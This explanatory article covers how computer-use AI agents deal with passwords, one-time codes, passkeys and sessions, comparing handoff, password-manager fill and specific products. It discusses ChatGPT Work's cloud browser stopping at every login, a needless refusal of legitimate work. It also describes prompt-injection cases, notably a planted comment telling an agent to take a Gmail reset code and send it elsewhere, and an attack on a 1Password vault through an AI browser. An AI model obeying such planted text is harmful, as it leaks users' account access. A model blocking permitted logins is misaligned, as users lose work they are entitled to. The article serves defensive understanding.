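# How computer-use agents should handle passwords, one-time codes and sign-in prompts

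## How signing in works and what a computer-use agent sees of it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a browser or desktop for a user by reading the screen or page and then clicking and typing. People use these agents to pay bills, move bookings or pull last month's figures from an office system, and much of this work requires signing in. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that found login pages on about 359,000 of the million most popular web domains.

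A login page prompts the agent for a secret, meaning any value that proves identity at sign-in: a password, a one-time code, a recovery code, or the key from which an app computes codes. Should the agent ever request, read, enter or pass on such a value, and on whose instruction? It can make two kinds of error: giving or entering a secret when it should have stopped (wrongful compliance), or stopping at a legitimate request that the user had authorised (needless refusal). An agent that avoids every login page will leak no passwords, but it can't complete tasks that require signing in, such as paying a bill.

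Most sign-in methods are older than computer-use agents. Their designers assumed that a person with a keyboard and a phone would be signing in, and several of the methods work less well when that assumption is wrong.

### What each method proves

To sign in, a person or agent gives a website evidence, which the website compares with what it has on file. A match never proves that whoever is signing in is the account holder.

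| Method | What a correct response proves to the website | How long a stolen copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Someone knows the string for this account | Until the user changes it |
| Texted or emailed code | Someone can read this phone's messages or this inbox | One use, within minutes |
| Authenticator code | Someone has the key that the app and the website share | One use, within about a minute |
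| Recovery code | Someone has the list that the website issued | Until someone uses it |
| Push approval | Someone holding the phone agreed to a sign-in | There is no lasting value to copy |
| Passkey | Someone controls the private key made for this website | A signature answers one request on one website |
| Session cookie | This browser signed in earlier | Until the session ends |

The word "someone" matters in nearly every row because the website can check only that the right value arrived, not who supplied it. This is true even of a second factor, a proof of identity in addition to the password that is meant to come from something else the person has or is.

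*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current US guidance on how far to trust each sign-in method. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published it in the summer of 2025 as SP 800-63B-4, replacing an edition from 2020. The detailed rules are in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, and they are strict about the familiar methods. Codes sent over the phone network are the only method classed as "restricted". A service that uses them has to offer an alternative, warn its users of the risk, and plan for when texted codes are no longer acceptable. NIST also advises checking for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending a code.

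NIST bars email as a channel for sign-in codes, though it still allows emailed codes that confirm an address or recover an account. NIST writes for government services, so many commercial sites still email sign-in codes. This matters for agents because an agent that a user has asked to sort an inbox can already read the codes sent there.

In the older form of push approval, the website sent a prompt to the user's phone and the user tapped to approve it. Attackers who already had a password learned to send repeated prompts until a tired user accepted one. NIST therefore no longer accepts approval by tapping alone, even if the screen asks the user to compare two numbers first. The sign-in must now transfer a value between the phone and the sign-in page, usually by having the user type it. Picking the right number from a short list does not count, since the user might guess.

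That rule is based on what NIST calls authentication intent. The person should have to respond explicitly to each sign-in request, so that nobody can use their phone or key without their knowledge. NIST counts typing in a code from an authenticator as evidence of intent. An agent that fetches the code and types it also passes the website's check, but the typing is no longer evidence that a person did anything.

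### How an authenticator app computes a code

Texted codes are random numbers that the website generates and sends. An authenticator app produces its codes without exchanging any messages with the website at sign-in. The app and the website hold the same secret key, and each uses the same calculation to get the code from that key and the current time.

M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, published the usual method, also known as RFC 6238. It divides time into steps of 30 seconds and numbers them:

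T = (current Unix time − T0) / X, rounded down

Unix time is the count of seconds since the start of 1970, T0 is normally zero, and X is the length of a step. The code is then

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

where K is the shared key. HMAC-SHA-1 is a keyed hash, a function that mixes the key with the step number and returns 20 bytes that nobody without the key can predict. Twenty bytes are too many to type, so the last operation cuts them down to a few digits. That part comes from an earlier scheme, which M'Raihi (2005), in *HOTP Algorithm*, describes with a counter in place of the clock.

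Both documents include test values for programmers, and the two sets are consistent with each other. The test key is the text "12345678901234567890". The calculation for a Unix time of 59 seconds is as follows.

1. Dividing 59 by 30 and rounding down gives T = 1. One second later T would be 2, and the code would change.
2. The keyed hash of the number 1 is, in hexadecimal, 75a48a19d4cbe100644e8ac1397eea747a2d33ab.
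3. The last byte is ab. Its second digit, b, stands for 11, and this decides where to cut. Counting from zero, the four bytes that start at position 11 are c1, 39, 7e and ea.
4. Setting the top bit of the first byte to zero turns c1 into 41, which avoids confusion over negative numbers. The result, 41397eea, is 1,094,287,082 in decimal.
5. The last eight digits are the code: 94287082. An app that shows six digits would display 287082.

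The website runs the same steps with its own copy of the key and compares the codes. Because clocks drift and people type slowly, it may also accept a slightly old code. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one extra step for network delay, which keeps a code valid for just under a minute. They also describe a looser setting that allows two extra steps for clock drift, so a code can stay valid for about 89 seconds. Once the website has accepted a code, it must refuse it if it is entered again.

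Guessing a one-time code is unlikely to work. M'Raihi gives the chance of success as s × v / 10^d, where s is the number of codes the website would accept at that moment, v is the number of tries and d is the number of digits. NIST caps consecutive failed tries at 100, so with six digits and one acceptable code the chance is 1 in 10,000.

The code depends only on the key and the current time, so it contains nothing about which website the user is looking at. Anyone who has the key can generate every future code as well as the present one. Letting an agent see one code therefore exposes about a minute of access, while giving it the key hands over the second factor until somebody replaces the key.

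### Why a false site can use a typed code but not a passkey

Phishing means luring someone to an impostor's page so that they hand over whatever proves who they are. Suppose a person types their password and a fresh code into a convincing copy of their bank's login page. The impostor can enter both on the real bank's site before the code expires, and the bank lets the impostor in because both are correct. Limiting each code to one use doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the first to use it.

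NIST does not count a sign-in method as phishing-resistant if it involves typing in a value by hand, whether the value came by text, from an app or from a printed list, because manual entry does not tie the code to the session in which the person meant to use it. NIST defines phishing resistance as a sign-in protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (whoever is signing in). When an agent signs in with a typed code, that means relying on the model to notice an impostor.

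A passkey is a cryptographic sign-in key that works only on the website it was made for. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets the rules for passkeys in the third edition of its *Web Authentication* standard (2026). At registration, an authenticator, which may be a phone, laptop, security key or piece of software, makes a pair of keys. It gives the public key to the website and keeps the private key, which it should not reveal to anyone, even the authenticator's owner. It stores the pair under the website's domain.

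At sign-in, the website sends a new random challenge, and the browser gives the authenticator the requesting domain. The authenticator looks for a key stored for that domain, prompts the user for confirmation such as a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint, and signs a response that covers the challenge and the address of the page. The website checks the signature with the public key.

The exchange fails if an impostor site sits between the user and the real website, even if nobody notices a misspelt name in the address bar. The browser reports the domain the page came from, which is the impostor's, and the authenticator has no key for that domain. If the authenticator somehow signed anyway, the signed address would be the impostor's and the real website would reject it.

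A passkey can work beyond the exact web address where it was created. A page at login.example.com can create a passkey for all of example.com, and the 2026 edition lets an operator use one passkey across related domains. The protection also depends on the browser reporting the domain correctly. NIST accepts tying a passkey to a domain in this way as phishing-resistant. It also accepts a stricter method, found in government smart cards, that ties the response to one encrypted connection. NIST requires phishing resistance at its highest assurance level.

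Passkeys are useful for computer-use agents because the model takes no part in comparing domains. A model that mistakes a fake page for the real one can still give away a typed code, but it can't give away a passkey that way. A passkey doesn't stop an agent from signing in to the right website and then doing the wrong thing there, since every check will have passed.

W3C distinguishes a test of user presence, typically a touch, from user verification, which uses a PIN or a fingerprint to tell one user from another. Touching a security key is, like solving a CAPTCHA puzzle, a human-presence check, a step meant to show that a person is there. It does not identify that person.

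### The session that follows

After a successful login, the website starts a session, a signed-in state that saves the user from entering the password again on every page. The session usually relies on a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. NIST's *Session Management* treats the cookie as a short-term secret, not as a means of authentication. An ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use the session. Newer techniques also require the browser to prove that it holds a key, which makes a stolen cookie less useful.

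An agent working in a browser where the user has already signed in needs no password, so a rule about passwords will not restrain it. The website has little information about who is clicking. NIST tells services not to treat an access token, a credential that lets an application act for a user, as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after the user has left. Sessions also end after a period without activity, and activity resets that timer. An agent's clicks would presumably reset it too, so the session may stay open after the user has walked away.

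Websites can ask users to sign in again during a session to confirm that they are still there. An agent can get this request in the middle of a task, long after the person who started the task has stopped watching.

### The agent's loop and where a secret enters it

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the basic loop. The developer's program, known as a harness, sends the model a task. The model replies with one or more actions, such as clicking, scrolling, typing, pressing a key or taking a screenshot. The harness carries out the actions, captures the new screen and sends it back. This repeats until the model returns no more actions.

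Guo and colleagues write the same loop as a function:

next action = Π(observation, task, background, history)

Here Π stands for the agent together with its model. The observation may be a screenshot, the page's underlying text and structure, or both. Some agents read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. The background is whatever the user has told the agent about themselves, and the history is the list of earlier observations and actions. Everything on the right-hand side makes up the model's context, which is the text and images it has when it chooses its next action.

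A secret can get into that context, or into the records around it, at several points.

1. The user writes a password into the task, or includes it in the background information.
2. A screenshot or page text shows a secret. It may be a code in an inbox or a notification, a page of recovery codes, or the key that a website displays when someone sets up an authenticator app. Password fields normally show dots, but NIST asks websites to offer a button that reveals the characters.
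3. The model produces the secret itself, as the text of a "type" action. Dots on the screen make no difference here, because the harness needs the actual characters in order to press the keys.
4. A web address contains the secret, as with an emailed sign-in link.
5. The harness supplies it. Some harnesses let the model write and run short programs, which can store values and use them again later. OpenAI advises developers to start the browser without the host machine's environment variables, a common place for programmers to keep keys.
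6. The model repeats the secret in a question to the user or in its closing report.

OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because the model then clicks more accurately. A six-digit code in the corner of a notification would be easy to read at that resolution.

Information that enters the agent's context also tends to stay there. In the scheme that Guo and colleagues describe, the agent uses its history in every later choice, so a password it saw at step 3 is still available at step 40, when it may be on a different website. The developer may also keep logs of screenshots and actions for debugging. This hardly matters for a one-time code after a minute or two, but each log is another place from which someone could steal a password or an authenticator key.

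The session cookie is an exception because it is a secret that an agent can, at least in principle, use without seeing. The browser attaches the cookie to requests by itself, and NIST advises websites to make it inaccessible to scripts on the page. An agent can therefore use a session all day without the cookie's value ever appearing in its context.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a page, email or document that the model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the user's request and the page's contents arrive in the same context, and nothing guarantees that the model will keep them apart. The planted text does not have to be visible to a person. Guo and colleagues list several routes that researchers have studied, including page structure and accessibility trees as well as pop-ups, banners and other things that appear in the screenshot.

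OpenAI tells developers to count only the user's direct instructions as permission and to treat web pages, PDFs, emails, calendar invitations, chats and tool outputs as untrusted. If something on screen looks like prompt injection or phishing, the agent should stop and ask the user.

That advice is hard to apply to sign-in, because genuine login pages also contain instructions, such as a request to enter the code from a text message. The model has to work out whether the user's task requires a login, and much of its evidence comes from a page that a stranger may have written.

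### Four acts that "handling a code" covers

A rule about whether an agent may "handle" one-time codes is too broad to be very useful, because "handle" covers at least four acts with different risks.

Requesting a code means pressing the button that makes the website send one. This does not yet disclose any secret. The harm is that the user gets a code they did not expect, and that repeated requests teach people to respond without thinking, as happened with push prompts. An agent stuck in a loop could request codes repeatedly by accident.

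To read a one-time code, an agent opens the inbox, messages or authenticator app and takes the code into its context. The code soon expires, but an agent that can open an inbox to find it can also read later codes and any account-recovery message. Reading the code also weakens the separation that makes a second factor useful. NIST still counts two channels as separate when both end on one device, provided that the device does not leak information between them "without the claimant's participation". An agent that copies a code from the messages window to the browser moves information between the channels. Whether the person signing in has participated depends on what they agreed to beforehand, which the website cannot check.

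The effect of entering a code depends almost entirely on whose page the agent types it into. Entering it on the real website, for a task the user asked for, completes an ordinary login, but entering it on a fake one gives an impostor the code they need. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, so the agent should have the user's consent before it types, not just before it presses "submit".

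Relaying a code means sending it to someone else, in a chat, an email or a message to another agent. The recipient can use the code until it expires, and the website cannot distinguish them from the user. Relaying is sometimes innocent. For example, NIST notes that families may share a phone that receives codes, and one member may well need to pass a code to another. But such cases are rare enough that an agent has good reason to be most suspicious of relaying codes, especially when anyone other than the user asks for it.

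Different parties can also perform these acts. A user might let an agent request a code but read and type it themselves, or type the password themselves and let the agent fetch the code. There are four competing views on how to divide the work. The first is handoff, where the agent stops at every sign-in and the person enters the secret. The second is brokered fill, where separate software, usually a password manager, enters the secret after approval without showing it to the model. The third is to let the agent hold passwords and generate or read codes itself, so that it can work unattended. The fourth is delegated access, where the agent works with limited, revocable permission issued in its own name instead of signing in as the person.

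## The view that the person should type every password and code

The main argument for handoff, in which the person enters the secret, is that a model can't leak what it never had. If a password never enters the context, it can't later appear in a message to someone else or in a developer's log, and text planted on another page can't get the model to reveal it. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it holds even if the model is easily tricked.

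The other argument is that the person sees each sign-in, so they learn which account the agent is about to use and can refuse if the task shouldn't need it. NIST also treats typing a code as evidence that someone meant to sign in, and that assumption holds when the person types it rather than the agent.

*Browser login + X/Twitter posting*, part of the documentation for an agent called OpenClaw, gives a practical reason too: automated logins often trigger a site's anti-bot defences and can lock the account. It therefore advises users to sign in by hand and keep their credentials from the model. OpenAI similarly tells developers who build their own agents to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots.

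### From takeover mode to a sign-in form

OpenAI released its Operator agent in January 2025 as a preview for some US ChatGPT subscribers. Operator worked in a remote browser, and the user could take control at any time. *Introducing Operator* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the model to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. During a takeover, Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered.

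These were two separate safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to ask the user to take over, so that safeguard could fail if the model misjudged a page. The surrounding software appears to have stopped the screenshots. OpenAI also required users to supervise Operator closely on email and financial sites, and trained it to decline some tasks, such as banking transactions.

In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, describes much the same takeover process as Operator's. The agent paused at a login so the user could take control, and the software took no screenshots during that time. Cookies stayed in the remote browser afterwards, so the user did not have to sign in every time.

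The next product, ChatGPT Work, was stricter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that this agent for longer tasks launched on July 9, 2026. Its cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can continue after the user has shut their own. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser worked only on public pages, accepted no credentials, did not work with password managers, and stopped the task at any login. This prevented wrongful compliance at the login page, but it also meant that the agent needlessly refused every legitimate login, so it could look up a restaurant table but not an electricity bill.

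The ban covered only the remote browser. In the same month, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* described a browser on the user's own computer in which ChatGPT would wait while the user signed in. The ban lasted less than seven weeks, until August 25, 2026, when OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers use the remote browser with some signed-in websites.

Users now type into a separate form instead of taking over the whole browser. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the procedure:

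1. The agent reaches a sign-in page that the service supports, and pauses. Under the default setting, ChatGPT will already have asked the user before opening a new website.
2. A second model reviews the sign-in request and the place where the user's information would go, looking for signs of phishing or deception. It does this before the user sees the request.
3. The user can review the web address and a preview of the sign-in form, and can inspect the live website before going on.
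4. The user enters a username and password, and a code if the website wants one. Credentials that the user enters in the form go directly to the remote browser.
5. The agent resumes the task in the signed-in session. Later tasks can use the same session until it expires or the user clears that website's data in the settings.

Operator's method is now the fallback. If the agent gets stuck, it can still ask the user to take over the browser through a link that works on a phone or a computer.

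OpenAI says the model can't see the username and password, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. It doesn't say this about the code. The software may well hide the code too, but users can't tell from the help page. This omission matters less than it would for a password, since a code is useless once the website has accepted it.

The form also sends the password through OpenAI's systems, even though the model doesn't see it. The user doesn't control the computer it passes through and has to take OpenAI's word that nothing along the way retains it, which wouldn't be necessary if they signed in on their own laptop.

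### Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a browser extension called Claude in Chrome. The agent works in the user's own browser, with the accounts already open there. Anthropic's help pages contradict each other on typing secrets, so its rules are less clear than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, as it stood on November 21, 2026, lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do. Elsewhere, the same page lists entering sensitive information as a high-risk action for which Claude asks the user to confirm, which would be unnecessary if the ban were absolute.

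Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as worded on August 30, 2026, is less strict, allowing Claude to enter "potentially sensitive information" into a website if the user gives explicit permission. Claude must ask even on a site where the user has allowed all actions. The guide's list of prohibited actions includes making purchases, creating accounts and handling sensitive credit card or ID data, but it doesn't mention passwords or one-time codes.

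Perhaps Anthropic means that "potentially sensitive" information, such as a home address, needs permission, while plainly sensitive information, such as a password, is prohibited. Neither page defines the terms. The ban comes with a note that Claude can use the password manager 1Password to complete tasks that require a login, without handling the credential itself, which suggests that Anthropic counts passwords as sensitive data. That reading still doesn't explain the confirmation step. The two pages don't make clear whether Claude should comply when a user explicitly tells it to type a password.

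The permissions guide also describes a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. Yet Anthropic requires explicit permission for potentially sensitive input "regardless of your permission mode". Both statements can be true only if Claude pauses for such input anyway, or if the user's original instruction can count as permission.

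Anthropic is clearer about Claude Code, its programming tool, which can operate a browser through the same extension. Anthropic describes an ordinary handoff, in which Claude pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to deal with it.

A secret can still enter the agent's context when the user types it by hand. Anthropic warns that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that whatever is visible becomes part of the conversation. The box for a one-time code often shows the digits, so a screenshot could include a code that the user typed. OpenAI's takeover mode avoided this by suspending screenshots, and any version of handoff needs an equivalent safeguard.

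### When the person is away

OpenAI presents the cloud browser as a way to hand over a task and leave. But if the agent reaches a login page at midnight, the task waits until the user wakes up. OpenAI's help page gives no limit on how long it will wait.

The user may also come back and find that the handoff doesn't work. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) tried the new sign-in procedure the day after its release. It never worked in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login, and at other times the agent asked Voorhees to take over, but the controls froze or no login panel appeared. The procedure worked better on an iPhone. Voorhees logged in to one site with a simple username and password through the form, but Apple's dashboard for affiliate links required a manual takeover and several rounds of CAPTCHA. After login, the agent collected and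 analysed the data as asked.

This is one person's experience of a new feature, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since. But interruptions had also caused trouble in the older product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI warned users that after a takeover, the agent might have to re-establish the run or prompt them again.

Handoff can often work even though codes expire. An authenticator app shows a fresh code whenever the person opens it, so it doesn't matter if they are late. The time limit on a texted or emailed code starts when the website sends it. If the agent presses "send code" before pausing for the person, the code may expire before they pick up their phone. The agent can avoid this by pausing before it requests the code. OpenAI's form should often avoid the problem already, because many websites send the code only after accepting the password, and by then the person is present. Handoff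 works less well when a website asks for another code in the middle of a task, hours after the person has left, because the agent can only wait. This makes it a poor fit for agents meant to work continuously, such as the "dots" that OpenAI introduced in September 2026.

Both companies reduce the waiting by keeping sessions open. Voorhees signed in to two sites on the iPhone and could then use them through ChatGPT on the Mac as well. This weakens the claim that the person sees each sign-in, because after the first one they may not see another until the session expires.

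Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that the session is a bigger concern than the password, because the session cookie sits in a remote browser, out of the user's sight, and is enough to open the account. That seems right for websites that use ordinary session cookies. Hiding the password still has value, since a stolen password can outlast any session and may work on other sites where the user has reused it. But a user who thinks handoff approves only one visit is mistaken, because the remote browser can stay signed in afterward.

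Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a separate browser for Claude inside the desktop app. Users can sign in to sites one at a time, and Claude keeps those logins for later sessions. They can also import cookies from their usual browser. Every site on the import list starts out selected, so users have to clear the ones they don't want to share. Anthropic labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and lists them first, which should help. Even so, a hurried user could give Claude access to dozens of accounts without typing a password.

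Requiring a new sign-in for every task would once again let the person see each one, but it would interrupt them much more often. Few people would want that for a parcel-tracking site. The interruptions seem more worthwhile for a bank or an email account, and a ChatGPT user can already force a new sign-in by clearing the site's data after each task. Anthropic is more cautious and strongly advises against using either of its browser tools for financial accounts or medical information.

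### Secrets that reach the model anyway

Handoff restricts the agent but not the user, who can paste a password into the chat at any time. OpenAI has repeatedly warned against this, asking cloud-browser users in July 2026 not to share passwords or payment details in the chat. The current page adds security codes to the list, now that users have a reason to enter them. OpenAI evidently expects some users to paste secrets, though its warnings don't show how often they do. A user might paste a texted code into the chat because the sign-in form has frozen, the code is about to expire, and the chat box is the quickest place to put it.

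A secret in the chat is in both the model's context and the conversation history. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent chats and screenshots until the user deleted them, then took up to 90 days to remove them from its systems, so a pasted password could remain on file for months. A limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors could see this content for purposes such as investigating abuse or giving support.

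An agent has good reason to refuse to type a password the user has pasted, even though the user has plainly authorised the login and refusing doesn't remove the password from the context. OpenAI's form comes with a phishing review and shows the address, and typing a pasted password skips both. The agent would do better to send the user to the form and suggest that they change the password afterwards. Refusing to type a one-time code has less benefit, because the code will soon be useless either way.

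The agent can also obtain a code that the user never pasted. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent gives an example in which a user asks the agent to find a restaurant, using their calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. Typing every password by hand would not prevent this, because the agent can read the inbox.

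Agents can now read text messages as well. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT's desktop app read and search Apple Messages, including ordinary SMS, on recent Macs. Someone who uses it may type every texted code themselves while the agent has access to the same message. The claim that "a model can't leak what it never had" is true of such a code only if the user also keeps the agent out of their messages. OpenAI advised users to enable only the apps that a task needs, which helps unless the task itself involves email. Codes are more reliably kept from the agent if they come from an authenticator app on a phone it can't reach.

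### A person on a page the agent chose

Having the user type passwords and codes hides them from the model but doesn't protect them from impostors, and it could even make some phishing easier. Suppose the agent follows a bad link to an impostor's copy of the user's bank site and, as the rule requires, pauses and asks the user to sign in. Because the request comes from a service they trust, during a task they asked for, the user may well check the address less carefully than they would after clicking a link in a strange email. They also didn't choose the page or watch the steps that led to it.

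OpenAI's form defends against this with a second model's review and with an address and preview that the user can check. The second model helps only when it notices something the first one missed, and a page good enough to fool one might fool both. OpenAI's help page has no figures for how many false pages the review catches or how many genuine ones it flags. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards do not eliminate every risk.

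The address helps only if the user reads it and knows what it should be. People who see the same form several times a day will probably stop checking, much as they learned to tap "approve" on push prompts. NIST does not classify typed passwords and codes as phishing-resistant, no matter who types them, so under handoff the user has to watch for phishing, with some help from a model.

Users can reduce the risk by opening the website from their own bookmark and signing in before they give the agent its task, so that the agent never chooses the login page. This works in Claude in Chrome and in other tools that share the user's browser. It also moves the interruption to the start, when the user is still at the keyboard, but it doesn't help if the website asks them to sign in again later.

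A passkey would be stronger because it won't work on a fake page, even one that fools both the user and the agent. But OpenAI describes its cloud-browser form as taking a username, a password and a code, and passkeys are awkward to use with a remote browser because the private key is usually on the user's device. Handoff gives the best protection when the agent works on the user's own machine and the website accepts passkeys. It gives less protection in the remote browser, where the user can leave the agent to work alone.

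## The view that a password manager should fill the secret out of the agent's sight

In brokered fill, a password manager enters the secret once the person approves. Like handoff, this keeps passwords from the model, but the person doesn't have to type them. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) presents this as a way to avoid a bad choice between giving the agent a password and doing the task yourself. In one example, someone whose Audible credits are about to expire asks Claude to choose a title from their wishlist, approves one sign-in, and gets the audiobook without typing a password or a code.

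The case for this view probably rests more on security than on convenience. A password manager records which website each password belongs to and can check that record against the page's address before it enters anything, which neither a model nor a busy person does reliably. The password manager can also generate a new authenticator code when the website requires one, so the user doesn't have to find their phone.

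The design's main advocate is 1Password, a password manager company that sells it and also publishes a benchmark of how safely agents handle credentials. Most of what is known about the integration comes from 1Password and its partner Anthropic, and it describes how the software should work, not how it performed in outside tests. The launch post, which Cohen and Culea wrote for 1Password, also overstates the design's novelty. They write that there had been no secure, easy way for agents to use credentials without exposing them, but OpenAI's Operator had let people sign in out of the model's sight 18 months earlier, though less conveniently. 1Password's security documentation is more careful, and it is detailed enough to follow the design from start to finish.

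### From pairing to the approval prompt

1Password for Claude came out for Macs on July 16, 2026, and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paying subscribers. It needs the desktop app and browser extension from each company.

The two desktop apps first have to pair, which the user approves once for each 1Password account. According to 1Password, its app uses the operating system to check Claude's code signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who published a program and whether anyone has altered it. The signature must be valid, the app must be on 1Password's list of trusted partners, and the publisher must be Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. If Claude passes, a prompt names the app and the user confirms with a fingerprint or their account password.

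Pairing identifies the app, but one app can run many tasks, so 1Password issues new cryptographic keys for each run of the agent. Every later request must include proof that the sender holds those keys, and a login approved for one run is invisible to the others. The keys also keep out other browser extensions, which can try to send messages to 1Password's extension but get nothing back without the keys.

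1Password relies on the Claude app to label these runs accurately, and lists this trust among the risks it accepts. A compromised Claude app could send its own requests, though the user would still have to approve each release. 1Password also accepts the risk of an attacker who has administrative control of the Mac or can run programs under the user's account. Such an attacker could also record a password as the user typed it, so this risk is hardly a reason to prefer handoff.

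When Claude reaches a login page, it tells 1Password which site it is signing in to and can add a short reason. 1Password treats the whole request as untrusted. It uses the request to find matching logins and shows it as plain text in the approval prompt. This is sensible, since prompt injection can change what an agent asks for. Planted text can't make the request open the vault or draw an imitation of 1Password's window, but it can still make the stated reason false.

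The prompt shows the matching logins with a selection already made. The user can choose a different login, add others or refuse, and confirms with biometrics such as a fingerprint. 1Password says that there are no standing approvals and that the next request brings another prompt. However, approved logins stay available until the agent's run ends, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one task could cover several websites without repeated login requests. Both accounts could be accurate if the user approves several logins at once.

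This should help with one problem with handoff. If a website signs the agent out three hours into a task, 1Password can presumably fill the approved login again while the person is away. The first sign-in still has to wait for them.

### Filling the form while the agent isn't looking

After approval, the desktop app sends the selected logins to 1Password's browser extension over an encrypted channel. With Claude, all of this happens on the user's Mac, and the passwords don't pass through either company's servers. The extension then signs in as follows:

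1. Claude stops reading and tracking the page.
2. The extension enters the login, provided that the page matches a website saved with it.
3. It submits the form and checks that the submission actually happened.
4. If the submission failed, it clears every value it entered.
5. It reports success or failure, and Claude starts reading the page again.

The pause prevents a screenshot from capturing the code as the user types it, which can happen with handoff. It doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it presumably depends on Anthropic's software, which reads the page, so 1Password has to trust its partner here as well. Clearing the form after a failed login matters because an agent that reads the page's underlying contents might find the password there, even though dots hide it on the screen.

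Once the extension has submitted the form, the website and any script running on that page can read the password. 1Password accepts this risk too, and points out that it is the same when a person signs in.

The extension holds approved logins encrypted in memory and never writes them to disk. It destroys them when the agent reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest. The nine-hour limit matters most when an agent gets stuck and never reports completion. The limit applies only to 1Password's copy of the login, so a website that keeps people signed in for a month will keep the agent signed in for a month too.

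Claude can see each approved login's title, username or email address, and saved websites. Otherwise it gets only reports of success or failure. Cohen and Culea's claim that Claude never sees the "vault item" is therefore slightly too strong. These details are much less useful to a thief than a password, but they enter the model's context, and a login whose title names a clinic could reveal something private.

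An agent in control of a browser might also try to use the password manager's own buttons. Researchers have demonstrated an attack on a 1Password vault through Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. To reduce the risk, 1Password has an Agentic Mode that removes its suggestions and notifications from the tab the agent controls. It switches on even for people who haven't connected Claude to 1Password. The inconvenience to users is small. According to 1Password's setup guide, they can't use the extension to sign in to other websites while Claude is in control, unless they close Claude's group of tabs.

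### Why a lookalike page gets nothing

Suppose a user's bank is at bank.example, and the agent follows a bad link to a perfect copy at bank-login.example. If the agent asks for a login for the address it is on, 1Password finds no match to suggest. An agent fooled by the copy may instead ask for the bank.example login. 1Password then offers the real bank login, and a user who is also fooled approves it. The extension still enters nothing, because the page's address is not saved with that login and the check ignores what the page looks like.

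Passkeys rely on a similar comparison but protect more, because a user can still paste a password from the vault into the wrong page. The bank can't tell whether software checked the address first. 1Password for Claude doesn't currently support passkeys, so someone who has replaced their bank password with a passkey can't use this method at that bank. 1Password also warns that logins through another account, such as "Sign in with Google", may not work as intended.

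Website matching works only if the saved address is right. A user may have saved the login on a fake page. An agent could make the same mistake when it opens an account, since 1Password's newer service for agents saves new account details in the vault. If the agent signed up on an impostor's site, the vault would presumably save that site's address, and later sign-ins there would match. The damage would be limited if the password was new and the user didn't use it anywhere else.

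Trying to fix a failed match can cause a more serious problem. When a website moves its login page, 1Password can fail to suggest the right login, so the setup guide tells users to edit the saved address to match the sign-in page exactly and try again. This is good advice if the page has moved, but following it on a lookalike page removes the only check that page had failed. Searching the prompt for another login should be safer, because the extension applies the same matching rule to whichever login the user picks.

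If the password manager finds no saved login that matches the page's address, the agent should treat this as a warning, tell the user which address it is on, and stop. If it asks the user to type the password instead, the user may enter it on the very page that the software rejected. The agent will sometimes stop needlessly, but the user can check by opening the website from their own bookmark.

Matching also can't protect a secret that has left the vault. OpenAI's always-on assistants, called dots, can sign in with saved passwords, but Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI's protections don't cover a password that the user pastes into the chat or puts in a document. Users also can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories, so someone who pasted a password couldn't directly check whether the dot had remembered it.

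1Password can compute an authenticator code because it holds the key, but it can't compute a code sent by text. The person has to type that code or let the agent read it from their messages, and letting the agent read it brings back the risk that brokered fill is supposed to remove. Keeping authenticator keys in the vault also has a drawback, because anyone who broke in would get both the password and the second factor.

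### Other agents and OpenAI's dots

1Password extended the design to other companies' agents on October 22, 2026, under the name 1Password for Agents. McNeal (2026) reported in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* that Meta's Muse and SpaceX Super Intelligence's Grok bot would come first. Claude Duet, Perplexity, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots were among those expected to follow.

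The basic exchange is the same. The agent proves its identity with a digital key, the person sees which login it is requesting and why, and 1Password fills the form if they approve. But 1Password notes that the frequency of approval requests may vary by integration, so someone used to Claude's prompts shouldn't assume they will appear as often with another agent.

In August, OpenAI lifted its ban on signing in through the cloud browser and began to support password managers there. Support for dots followed on December 2. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, a dot can get a saved login from ChatGPT Password Manager, a connected 1Password vault, or the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone once the user approves. Also on December 2, OpenAI let people in ChatGPT Business workspaces connect a personal 1Password account to ChatGPT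 Work.

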